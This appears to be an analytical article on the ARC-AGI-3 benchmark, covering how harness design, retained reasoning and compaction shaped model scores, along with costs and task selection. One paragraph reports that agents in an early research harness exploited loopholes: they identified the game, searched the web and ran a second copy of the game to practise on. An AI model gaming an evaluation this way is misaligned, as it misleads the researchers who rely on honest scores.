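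Finally, models sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept to a version of its old theory and got no further.

A model could start a game well and still score below 1%. In the game ar25, the player moves one piece, and another moves as its mirror image. Opus 4.7 had described this correctly by move 4 and went on to finish the first level, but it scored 0.15% for the whole game. That score means it needed between three and six times as many actions on that level as the human baseline.

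On the second level, the player can also move the line in which the pieces are mirrored. Opus 4.7 only discovered this at move 227. By then it had worked out both rules the study describes, but it began to reason about rules the game doesn't have, such as punching holes in shapes and needing a flip, instead of using the real ones to plan a solution. It did not finish the level.

GPT-5.5 failed at ar25 in a different way. It named the mirror effect but kept considering other possibilities, including Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, and never settled on reflection. The foundation found that in other games too, Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but failed to act on it.

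Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher, at 1.5%, which was then a record, but it made some of the same mistakes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model had worked out ar25's mirror rule by frame 5, including the column in which the pieces were reflected. It did well on early levels but still committed to a wrong intermediate goal.

These failures look real, but the study gives no counts, so we don't know how common each one was. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so the team studied it in a separate mode that drew out more explanation, where it may have played differently. More seriously, the study did not compare results with another harness, so the team could not tell whether a model was bad at combining what it had learned or no longer had access to it.

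### How the original harness handled memory

OpenAI looked into the harness because its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it could finish commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI describes a setup in which each move went roughly as follows:

1. The harness sent the model the current board as text, together with the earlier conversation.
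2. The model reasoned in private, often at length.
3. It replied with an action and, if it chose to, some notes.
4. The harness carried out the action and threw away the private reasoning, so that only the reply remained in the conversation.
5. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, including any notes in them.

The prompt told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could have written down any notes it needed. But OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages, which its own products retain, and to reply briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore saw a list of its past moves with short comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

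The 175,000-character limit was also tight for games like these. A board has 4,096 cells, each written as one character, so at most 42 boards fit. The human baseline for sc25 is 350 actions, and a model playing at that pace would see only about the last eighth of the game by the end. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the foundation's reference agents as even more restricted, seeing only the last three to five boards, though that may refer to different software.

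If the same limit applied to the ar25 run, the harness had deleted Opus 4.7's early moves long before move 227. By then, the model would have had access to the mirror rule only if it had kept copying it from one note to the next. The people who set the human baseline didn't need to do this, because they remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings changed. The model kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarised the older part of a long conversation (called compaction) instead of deleting it. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

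The drop in output tokens supports OpenAI's explanation. Models usually score higher when they reason more, but here the model scored higher with less reasoning. OpenAI noticed that the model thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. In one game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, the model finished all six levels.

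OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear which mattered more. It also stood to benefit from the result and could test only the public games. However, the foundation later found a similar gap on the semi-private games, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a minimal setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features.

### Harnesses with programming tools

Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below 100%. Other researchers gave models more than memory, usually a folder of files and the ability to run programs, and reached much higher scores on the public games.

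Fox, Wang and two colleagues at Duke University, whom the foundation had sponsored to try out the benchmark before launch, built one of the first such harnesses. It saves the history of the game and lets the model search it with Python code. The foundation reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with this one. On bp35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

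From the tr87 result, the foundation concluded that models could read the boards and use the controls well enough, which seems right. But the same result counts against its other conclusion, that harnesses do not carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't, because tr87 was new to the researchers. The foundation had asked them to target three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and they had access only to those.

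The game bp35 is also a poor example of the harness failing to generalize, because hardly any of the human testers finished it either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Duke harness at 50.2% over all 25 public games, a self-reported score from shortly before the launch. To reach that score, the harness would have had to average at least 43% on the other 22 games, even with 100% on the three it was designed for.

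In Arcgentica, a harness built by the software company Symbolica, the main agent never plays the game itself but directs four others that explore, propose theories, test them and solve levels. These agents send back short summaries, which keeps the main agent's conversation short. Fox and colleagues report that Arcgentica with Opus 4.6 scored 36.1% on the public games, or 39.0% under the current scoring rule. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion of the result, one commenter objected that a sufficiently complex harness can solve these games rather easily.

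Schema, which appeared in July, has the model write a program that predicts the next board from the current board and an action. The model tests the program against the moves it has already made, corrects it, and then uses it to search for a winning sequence of moves without making any in the real game. According to Schema's announcement, as quoted by westurner on Hacker News, it scored 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

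The 99% somewhat overstates Schema's performance, because Schema kept the better of up to two attempts at each game. Fox and colleagues calculate that it would have scored 84.4% if each attempt had ended after 500 actions. They put the cost of the counted attempts at $6,447. Still, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that the same two models scored only 42.83% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness. So more than half of Schema's score came from what it added to a setup that already had files and code.

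### Which parts of a harness help?

Fox and colleagues isolated the effect of memory better than these comparisons do. They gave GPT-5.5 the same coding tools with and without a game log containing every board, every action and a summary of the agent's plans. The model scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it.

The log was of little use without a good way to search it. When the model could only open and read files, it scored 23.1%. Keyword search raised this to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. In m0r0, a maze game where the player controls two blocks at once, the model with the log wrote a small simulation of the game and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

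In this study, GPT-5.5 did well on cd82, the game with the bucket of paint, with or without the log. Successful runs took a median of 213 actions with the log and 271 without it. In the replay study, the same model had been stuck on ideas about sand and flood-filling. Since GPT-5.5 was evidently able to understand the game, its confusion in the replays must have come at least partly from the conditions under which it played.

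Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much the more elaborate methods add to scores. All the agents had a command line and Python. The simplest had to keep a written description of the game, while the most elaborate also had to maintain a working simulation and check it against every recorded board. With GPT-5.4 at high effort, the simplest agent scored 34.2% and the most elaborate 39.2%. With GPT-5.5, they scored 58.9% and 65.6%. Changing the model made a bigger difference than adding the simulation and the checks.

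The table compares the official scores of five models with results from harnesses that kept more of their history or gave them tools.

| Model | Official score, semi-private games | Alternative harness | Score, public games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Coding agent with a written description (Rodionov) | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Coding agent with a full log (Fox and colleagues) | 42.4% |
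| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Coding agent without a log (Fox and colleagues) | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Coding agent with a written description (Rodionov) | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Retained reasoning and compaction (OpenAI) | 38.3% |

The two results for GPT-5.5 differ so much partly because Fox and colleagues stopped each game after 500 actions, while Rodionov allowed 1,500 on each level. A later model, Opus 4.8, also scored much higher with a harness than its official 1.5%. *Tycho* (2026) reports that it scored 79.07% on the public games with a harness that provided lasting records and a workspace but no simulation.

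The official scores are for different games, so differences between the games could explain part of each gap. In its paper, ARC Prize describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult than the public ones for both people and AI, but in its current testing policy it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the original harness, which fits the paper's description.

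But a difference of that size can't explain a rise from 0.20% to 34.2%. Models also scored close to zero on public games in the original harness. Opus 4.7 scored 0%, 0%, 0.15% and 2.04% on the four games for which the replay study gives its score.

### The case for a bare setup

The foundation knew before the launch that harnesses could raise scores a great deal, but it deliberately left them out of the official test because it wanted to know how a system copes with problems nobody has prepared it for. If an engineer studies the games and builds a good strategy for them into the software, the score partly measures the engineer's intelligence. People tested at the testing centre had no briefing on strategy and no computer to write programs on, so the foundation thought a model should do without them too.

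It also wanted to treat all companies alike, which is easier with one simple setup than with a different one for each model. It expected the best general ideas to end up inside the models anyway. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for getting models to reason step by step and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

These are good reasons to exclude a harness like Schema, whose search for winning moves suits small games with fixed rules, but weaker reasons to exclude compaction, which is useful in any long conversation and requires no knowledge of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had already accepted that models might use hidden tools behind a company's interface, so it is hard to see why the company's memory features should count as outside help.

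Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code are harder to classify. Companies built them for programming rather than for these games, but they let a model use a search program to plan, which the human testers could not do. They also don't guarantee a good score. OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution, scored only 5.2% on the public games when the foundation adapted it to play them in May 2026.

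Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether a harness needs a human designer by having models write their own for ARC-AGI-3, from a minimal starting point and without human edits. Each model then saw how its harness performed on five public games and revised it twice. The researchers tested every version on the other 20 public games, which the models had received no feedback on.

The 27 original harnesses averaged 24.5% on those 20 games, with individual results ranging from zero to near the maximum. So a large gain doesn't require human ingenuity, at least with models from later in 2026. After two revisions, the average had risen by 8.4 points on the five games the models had learned from but by only 2.8 on the others. Most of what the models gained from studying particular games didn't carry over, which supports the foundation's worry about overfitting.

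Public scores can also be too high because agents exploit loopholes in the harness. Rodionov found that in early versions of his harness, an agent could identify the game it was playing, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to practise on. He closed these loopholes and used none of the affected results, but other harnesses may have similar loopholes.

### Chollet's reply and the two official setups

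The foundation first answered OpenAI by defending its standard setup as the fairest way to compare models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet then accepted general settings if a company offered them to all outside developers and had not created them for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. He still ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format.

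Chollet said the foundation had talked at length with OpenAI about how to test its models, especially about compaction. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took his reply as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

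The original setup may not have treated the companies equally either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, using the same harness for every model would have handicapped some more than others.

When ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra, it began reporting two scores for ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, as before. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, as OpenAI had asked. Neither harness gives the model the programming tools of Schema or the Duke harness. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

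### How much does each explanation account for?

On the public games, the harness seems to account for most of the difference between scoring near zero and scoring about a third. The best evidence comes from GPT-5.4, which the foundation tested at launch. At high effort, it scored 0.20% officially and 34.2% when run as a coding agent that only had to keep a written description of the game. The model predates the release of most of the public games, so it is very unlikely to have learned them in training. The scoring rule made the original gap look even bigger, because a model that forgets and has to repeat its experiments loses credit in proportion to the square of the extra actions.

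Weaknesses in the models explain much of the rest. In Rodionov's simplest agent, GPT-5.4 scored 34.2% at high effort and GPT-5.5 scored 58.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol finished every level at its highest effort. The later models may have seen the public games in training, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because scores also rose on the semi-private games in the foundation's official tests, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

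The harness and the models' weaknesses also made each other worse. The original setup allowed notes, so a model that knew what to write down could have made up for much of the lost reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% under similar conditions shows. The launch models were poor at taking notes, but this is a much narrower weakness than being unable to learn a new game.

The estimate of a third applies only to the public games, since none of these harness studies covered the hidden games, which the foundation designed to be unlike the public ones. It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.4's improvement came from memory and how much from being able to write programs. OpenAI tested its two memory settings only on GPT-5.6 Sol, so we don't know how much they alone would have raised the score of a model from the launch.

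## How did models reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3?

The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 99.95% in early September. During those two months the models became much better at the games, and the ARC Prize Foundation began testing them in a second harness that preserves more of their memory.

### From 7.8% to 100%

GPT-5.6 Sol held the record for about two weeks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on July 24 and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, so it might have scored higher at maximum effort.

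According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 played four of those five games at or above human level. It was also the first model the foundation had seen translate games into algebra and work out equations for reflections. Such an equation is useful in a game like ar25, where one piece moves as the mirror image of another. If the mirror is in column 30, the model can calculate, without making a move, that a piece in column 20 has its reflection in column 40.

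OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on September 2. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves more of a model's memory. By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
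| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | — | 99.1% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores come from the original harness, which worked much like the Standard one. Faisal reports the Standard scores for the October and November models. ARC Prize's results list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. For both Astra models and Gemini 4 Argon, that score matches the reported Provider Adapter score, so the scores for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon probably come from the Provider Adapter too.

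Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) objects in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that these scores come from different harnesses. The fairer comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for two months. Astra was also far ahead when both models had their memory features, scoring about 99% on the semi-private games, while Sol had scored 38.3% on the public ones.

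The last gain was only 0.05 points, from Astra's 99.95% in September to 100%. Astra must have already finished every level of every hidden game, because missing just the last level of one ten-level game would have lost it 18% of that game's score, or 0.33 points of the total over 55 games. It fell short of 100% only because it used a few too many actions somewhere.

### Memory mattered more than reasoning effort

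ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The costs in the table are for all 55 semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, score | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
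| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Provider Adapter harness, reasoning effort made little difference. The best and worst settings were less than two games apart, and each game is worth 1.8 points. Constantin points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in this harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

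The top row suggests that compaction may matter more than preserving hidden reasoning, a question OpenAI's July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had left open. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised Astra's score by more than 61 points, so most of that gain probably came from compaction.

In the Standard harness, Astra oddly did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all. One possible reason is that the harness discards hidden reasoning but keeps visible replies, where a model without hidden reasoning has to do its thinking. At low effort, the model may do some of that thinking in hidden reasoning instead. The foundation has not explained the result, and it may have run each setting only once.

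In each harness, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest, even though more reasoning usually costs more. A model that plans well needs fewer moves, and the developer pays for it to reread the conversation at each move. The savings from fewer moves probably exceeded the cost of the extra reasoning. Keeping the model's memory also saved money. Across 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

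### What a game costs

Astra cost about $342 per game at high effort in the Provider Adapter harness. The foundation puts the cost of a human tester at $12.78 per game attempted, based on a $115 fee for a session of about nine games. That may be too low, because the foundation's paper reports only about six attempts per participant, which would make the cost about $19 per attempt.

Astra also finished every game, while people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public ones. At that rate, human testers cost between $35 and $51 per finished game, including the $5 bonus. Astra cost about seven to ten times as much, compared with 27 times if we use the foundation's figure. If people finish the hidden games less often, the difference is even smaller.

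ARC Prize prefers to compare Astra's cost with the cost of the energy a human brain uses, since most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part. At 20 watts and ordinary electricity prices, that energy costs 0.6 cents for a 90-minute session. People look much cheaper on this measure, but it counts only the brain's energy, while Astra's commercial price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff.

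OPINE-World, the harness in which a model writes a program that predicts the game, is a cheaper way to play. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists its cost as $1,040 for the 25 public games, or about $42 per game. That is close to what a finished game cost with human testers, but OPINE-World scored only 78.4%.

### How Astra kept track of a game

In the Standard harness, a model has to decide what to write down, and the replays suggest that Astra was unusually good at this. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented while playing. Other models had done something similar, but Astra's notes were denser and more precise.

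In s5i5, the game with the coloured bars, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 are colours, so the plan is to lengthen bar 8 to 3, pull bar 10 back to 2, then shorten bar 8 to 1. A second note lists which cell to click for each operation, such as (49,18) to rotate. In another game, wa30, Astra wrote down the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

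In this shorthand, the three-step plan takes about 40 characters, while a single board takes 4,096. A model that writes such notes can copy its whole understanding of a game forward using very little text, even if the harness deletes the old boards.

The notes also have to be correct. The launch models could have written "the other piece is a mirror image" just as briefly, but they often had the wrong theory or kept switching between several. So Astra's 62.7% reflects better understanding as well as better note-taking, though the replays do not show how much each contributed. Its remaining failures in the Standard harness seem to be mostly due to limited memory, because it solved nearly all of the same games with its memory features.

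### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, the foundation expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing AI from people. It thought that even an AI that solved a game might need to explore far more than a person would. It had good reason to think so, because the winning program in the 2025 preview needed vastly more moves than people did.

Astra proved this expectation wrong within six months. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize still thinks the expectation holds for brute-force methods, but no longer for the leading models.

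This is a real achievement, because a player who explores at random cannot finish these games in so few moves. But the comparison with humans favours models in some ways. The score does not count reasoning between moves, and a model can reason for as long as its settings allow. The human testers were short of time and earned the same bonus however many moves they took, so it often made more sense for them to try something than to think it through.

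Models also receive the board as exact numbers, so they can calculate distances that a person judges by eye. However, nobody told Astra to save moves. According to OpenAI, models have no information about how the foundation will score them and cannot see their score as they play.

A new human study that paid people for using fewer actions would show how much of Astra's lead comes from these conditions. People would probably use fewer actions than the current baseline, but it is hard to say whether they would use half as many.

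### What models do when they can run code

The foundation also tested Astra with programming tools, in PRO-LONG, the harness by Fox and colleagues that keeps a searchable log of the game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a version of it built with an open-source toolkit for AI agents. It works like this:

1. The software saves the current board to one file and adds it to another that holds the history of the whole game.
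2. It starts the agent, which can search the history and write small programs to test its ideas.
3. The agent writes a list of moves to a third file.
4. The software checks that the moves are valid, makes them and records the results. When the list runs out, it starts the agent again.

With this harness, Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the 25 public games and wrote 734 scripts, or about 29 per game. Its official score, on different games, was 30.2%. Opus 5 came out four months after the public games, so its training data may have included them. But GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public and semi-private games were only about 6 points apart in the original harness, so Opus 5's 70-point gap is very hard to explain by the choice of games alone.

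PRO-LONG also used about a sixth to a quarter as many billed tokens as Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores, according to a finding cited in Strands Agents.

In PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own set of programs for each game. In tu93, the maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program that found routes. It then wrote a second with rules for combat and a third that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on the board. For longer games, Astra built small libraries of reusable code.

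Opus 5 may have needed such tools to come close to 100%, but Astra scored about 99% in the Provider Adapter harness without running any code. It could apparently do enough of the calculation in its reasoning, as long as it retained the results.

### The offline competition

The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition offers more evidence of what tools can add, because the offline entries could run code but had to rely on smaller models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second. The $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed. Fox and colleagues won first place among papers with the method behind PRO-LONG.

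Tufa Labs had already won a milestone prize in June with a system called The Duck. It used Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and treated each game as a programming exercise. The model worked in a live Python session where the game state was available as variables. It could view the board as a picture or text, or zoom in on a region.

When the conversation grew too long, The Duck deleted the oldest messages, as the foundation's original harness did. This probably did less harm than in the original harness because the model could use the Python session to store what it had learned. Tufa Labs said its gains came from better models and from letting them see pictures. The team's hand-designed tools made the results worse.

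The second- and third-placed entries in June were simpler. Both showed pictures of the board to Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, and asked it for the next move or short series of moves. The developer of the third-placed entry had also tried generating several candidate moves and choosing among them, but got the best score with those features turned off. The developer also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones, which supports the foundation's claim that the two sets differ in kind.

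It is unclear how much the winning program changed between June and December. Still, 72.56% is a remarkable score for a program without access to any company's servers, nine months after the best commercial models scored 0.5%. Those models had to play without code and on a different set of hidden games, so the difference in scores reflects more than progress in the models.

### What remains uneven

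With the Provider Adapter, the leading models now score within about three points of one another, and ARC-AGI-3 is close to saturation. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in that setup. The gaps are larger with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%.

One plausible reason is that OpenAI's models reply briefly. If Anthropic's model writes more in its replies, it loses less information between moves. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with the Provider Adapter, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. All three models can evidently learn the games, but none reliably writes down everything it will need later.

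The gap between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is larger. In ARC Prize's results, some models do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but score almost nothing on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 61.8% | 0.2% |
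| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's model also does well on other tests. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives it 45 on an index that combines ten of them, compared with a median of 19 for similar models.

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles may be easier to practise for than the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3. If so, a model whose ARC-AGI-2 score came in large part from practice would do badly on ARC-AGI-3.

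The tests also require different abilities. The solver sees all the information in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at once, but has to discover it in an ARC-AGI-3 game by making moves, sometimes hundreds of them. A model could be good at finding rules in examples but bad at deciding what to try next, so its ARC-AGI-2 score could be genuine even if it does poorly on ARC-AGI-3.

The choice of harness could also explain part of the split. The results list seems to give each model's better score, and the Provider Adapter depends on features of a company's own interface. The foundation may therefore have tested DeepSeek's model and Inkling 2 Small only in the Standard harness, and Sonnet 5.5 in both. If so, we should compare their scores with the 50% to 81% that the leading models get in the Standard harness, which still leaves a wide gap.

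A large gap between a model's ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores can be misleading. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, much like DeepSeek's model in October, but its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when it could use its memory features.

The scoring rule also exaggerates the split. A model that finished the first two levels of every six-level game, using 50% more actions than the baseline, would score only about 6%. So DeepSeek's model may be able to start most of the games but get stuck when they become harder.

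DeepSeek has released the model's weights, so other researchers could run it on the public games using PRO-LONG or compaction. If its score rose as much as Sol's did, the harness would explain much of the split. If its score stayed near 6%, that would suggest the model probably lacks some ability that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not test, or that a model can do without if it has practiced on them.

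## Were the tests aimed at the weaknesses of models?

We learn less about a model from a low score if the designers picked the tasks because models fail them. Critics say the ARC Prize Foundation looks for tasks that people can do and current AI cannot, so the first models to take each new test are bound to score near zero. They say that when later models catch up, the foundation releases a harder version, and headlines again report that AI has failed where people succeed.

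After ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, some commenters in online forums complained that the foundation had built the games around human advantages, and others saw a general habit of raising the bar whenever AI cleared it. In July, Alberto Romero asked in The Algorithmic Bridge whether the low scores were an artefact that would stop mattering once models had better memories. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that about 40% of the reaction to the launch was negative, but that serious people were rarely critical. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether the games were aimed at the weaknesses of models.

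The ARC Prize Foundation openly aims its tests at the weaknesses of AI models. It sums up its design philosophy as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and Chollet and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that ARC-AGI-2 targets what is feasible for people "but still out of reach for AI". Willison (2025) quotes Kamradt as saying that the tests draw attention to gaps that developers do not close just by scaling models up. It is less clear how narrowly the tests target those weaknesses, and how much that should change how we interpret the scores.

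### How the foundation chose the tasks

A designer can write tasks that models will probably fail, or can try many tasks on models and keep only the ones they fail. Filtering practically guarantees a low score, while writing hard tasks only makes one likely.

ARC Prize wrote tasks for ARC-AGI-2 with models in mind, and its list of changes includes new puzzles designed "to challenge AI reasoning systems based on study". But the technical report does not describe dropping any puzzle because a language model solved it. The candidates were new puzzles and unused ones from earlier versions, and each was kept only if at least two people had solved it. The designers also compared the puzzles and removed pairs that a single program could probably solve. They moved puzzles that most people found easy into the public training set, which made the test sets harder for everyone.

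The only filter based on what machines could do was the one that removed puzzles solved in the 2020 competition.

One figure from the launch suggests that the selection may have been stronger. The foundation used old puzzles it had carried over to estimate that the o3 preview would score 4%, although the model had solved 75.7% of the old semi-private set. The 2020 filter can't fully explain this drop. It would have removed about half of the old puzzles, and even if o3 had solved all of those, it must also have solved about half of the rest to reach 75.7%. So something else probably made the carried-over puzzles unusually hard for o3. Perhaps the easier ones had gone into the training set. The estimate may also rest on very few puzzles.

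The paper *ARC-AGI-3* does not describe filtering games by whether language models could solve them either. Besides requiring that at least two people finish each game, the foundation checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the introductory one. It also tested whether each game was new. For example, suppose that two games each need a 500-line program, but one 400-line program solves both. That is less than half the 1,000 lines of the two separate programs, so the games would count as too similar.

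The games were also not supposed to resemble existing video games, or to use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". These restrictions remove an advantage models have over people, since models are trained on text about far more games than anyone has played. They follow from Chollet's definition of intelligence, which excludes stored knowledge, but they also shift the comparison in people's favour.

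Some evidence suggests that the foundation did not simply discard games that AI could solve. Before the launch, harnesses from Duke University and Symbolica each solved all three public preview games, and the foundation kept all three in the final public set. However, official scores come from the hidden games, which we can't check in the same way.

### How selection weakens a low score

One could easily build a test on which models do well and people score zero, for example by asking for a translation of one paragraph into thirty languages. The result would show a real difference between people and models, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence.

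Harder tasks can also lower scores even if the systems being tested don't change. According to Vahdati and colleagues, more than 90% of systems solved the simplest ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which apply one uniform change to the whole grid. Success rates were 40–60% on puzzles about moving and reshaping objects, and below 10% on those that needed several steps of abstract reasoning. The same systems would have scored below 10% on a test made up only of the last kind.

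Bayes' rule shows how much a low score should change our minds. Suppose we want to know whether models lack some general ability that people have. Then

odds after a low score = odds before × (chance of a low score if models lack the ability / chance of a low score if they have it)

If we start with even odds, the answer depends on how the designers chose the tasks. The chances in this table are invented.

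| How the designers chose the tasks | Chance of a low score if models lack the ability | Chance if they have it | Probability that they lack it, after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from things people can do | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Wrote tasks they expected models to fail | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Kept only tasks that models had failed | 99% | 95% | 51% |

In the last row, the low score hardly matters, because the score would have been low either way. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 probably belong near the middle row. The foundation wrote or commissioned tasks that it expected to be hard for AI, but as far as its reports show, it did not filter them by running language models on them.

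Two other facts suggest that the selection was not extremely tight. The leading models from four companies all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If the designers had picked puzzles that exposed the quirks of one or two models, other companies' models should have done much better. OpenAI's o3-mini also rose only from 0.0% to 3.0% between two reports on ARC-AGI-2, and it should have improved noticeably if the designers had kept puzzles that a model failed once through bad luck. So the weaknesses were reliable and shared, though they could still have been narrow.

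Aiming at weaknesses had a drawback for the foundation too. Chollet and colleagues wanted ARC-AGI-2 to have a wider useful range of scores than its predecessor, so that it could separate systems of different ability. But at launch every model scored below 5%, and they treat scores that low as noise, so for its first few months the test could hardly rank the leading models.

### Later scores on the same tasks

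The designers could not choose hidden tasks to defeat models that did not exist yet, so a later model's score on a fixed test set is more informative than the scores at launch.

Suppose again that we start with even odds, this time that a model released a year after the test has the general ability. Suppose also that a model with the ability has a 50% chance of scoring above 90%, and a model without it has a 5% chance. A score above 90% would then make it 91% likely that the model has the ability. But if developers can also raise the score through practice on similar tasks, a model without the ability might have a 25% chance of scoring that high, and the probability would fall to 67%. How much we learn from the later scores depends on how much practice on similar tasks improves performance on the hidden ones.

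Before the scores rose, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. It would be inconsistent to take the launch scores seriously and then dismiss the rise to 99.9% five months later as just beating some puzzle games. ARC Prize has not dismissed it, and called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what models can do.

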